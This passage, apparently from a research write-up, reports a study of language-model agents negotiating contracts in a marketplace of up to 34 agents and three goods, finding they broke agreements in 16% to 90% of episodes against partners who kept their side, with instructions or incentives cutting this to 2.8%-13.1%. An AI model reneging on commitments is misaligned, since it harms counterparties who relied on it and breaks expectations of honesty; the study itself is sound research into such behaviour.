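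The agents often broke the contracts they had negotiated. They defected in 16% to 90% of episodes against partners who kept their side. Making the contracts easier to fulfil didn't solve this. Direct instructions not to defect, or incentives from an institution, cut the rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%. The agents earned considerably less as a result, so an owner who cares only about profit has a reason to leave such instructions out.

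These tests support the claim that language models can negotiate useful contracts in small, predictable settings. They are also evidence against relying on agents to comply voluntarily. The larger claim that such contracts would make a whole economy more efficient remains untested. The marketplace had at most 34 agents and three goods, and its agents traded less when they could sign contracts.
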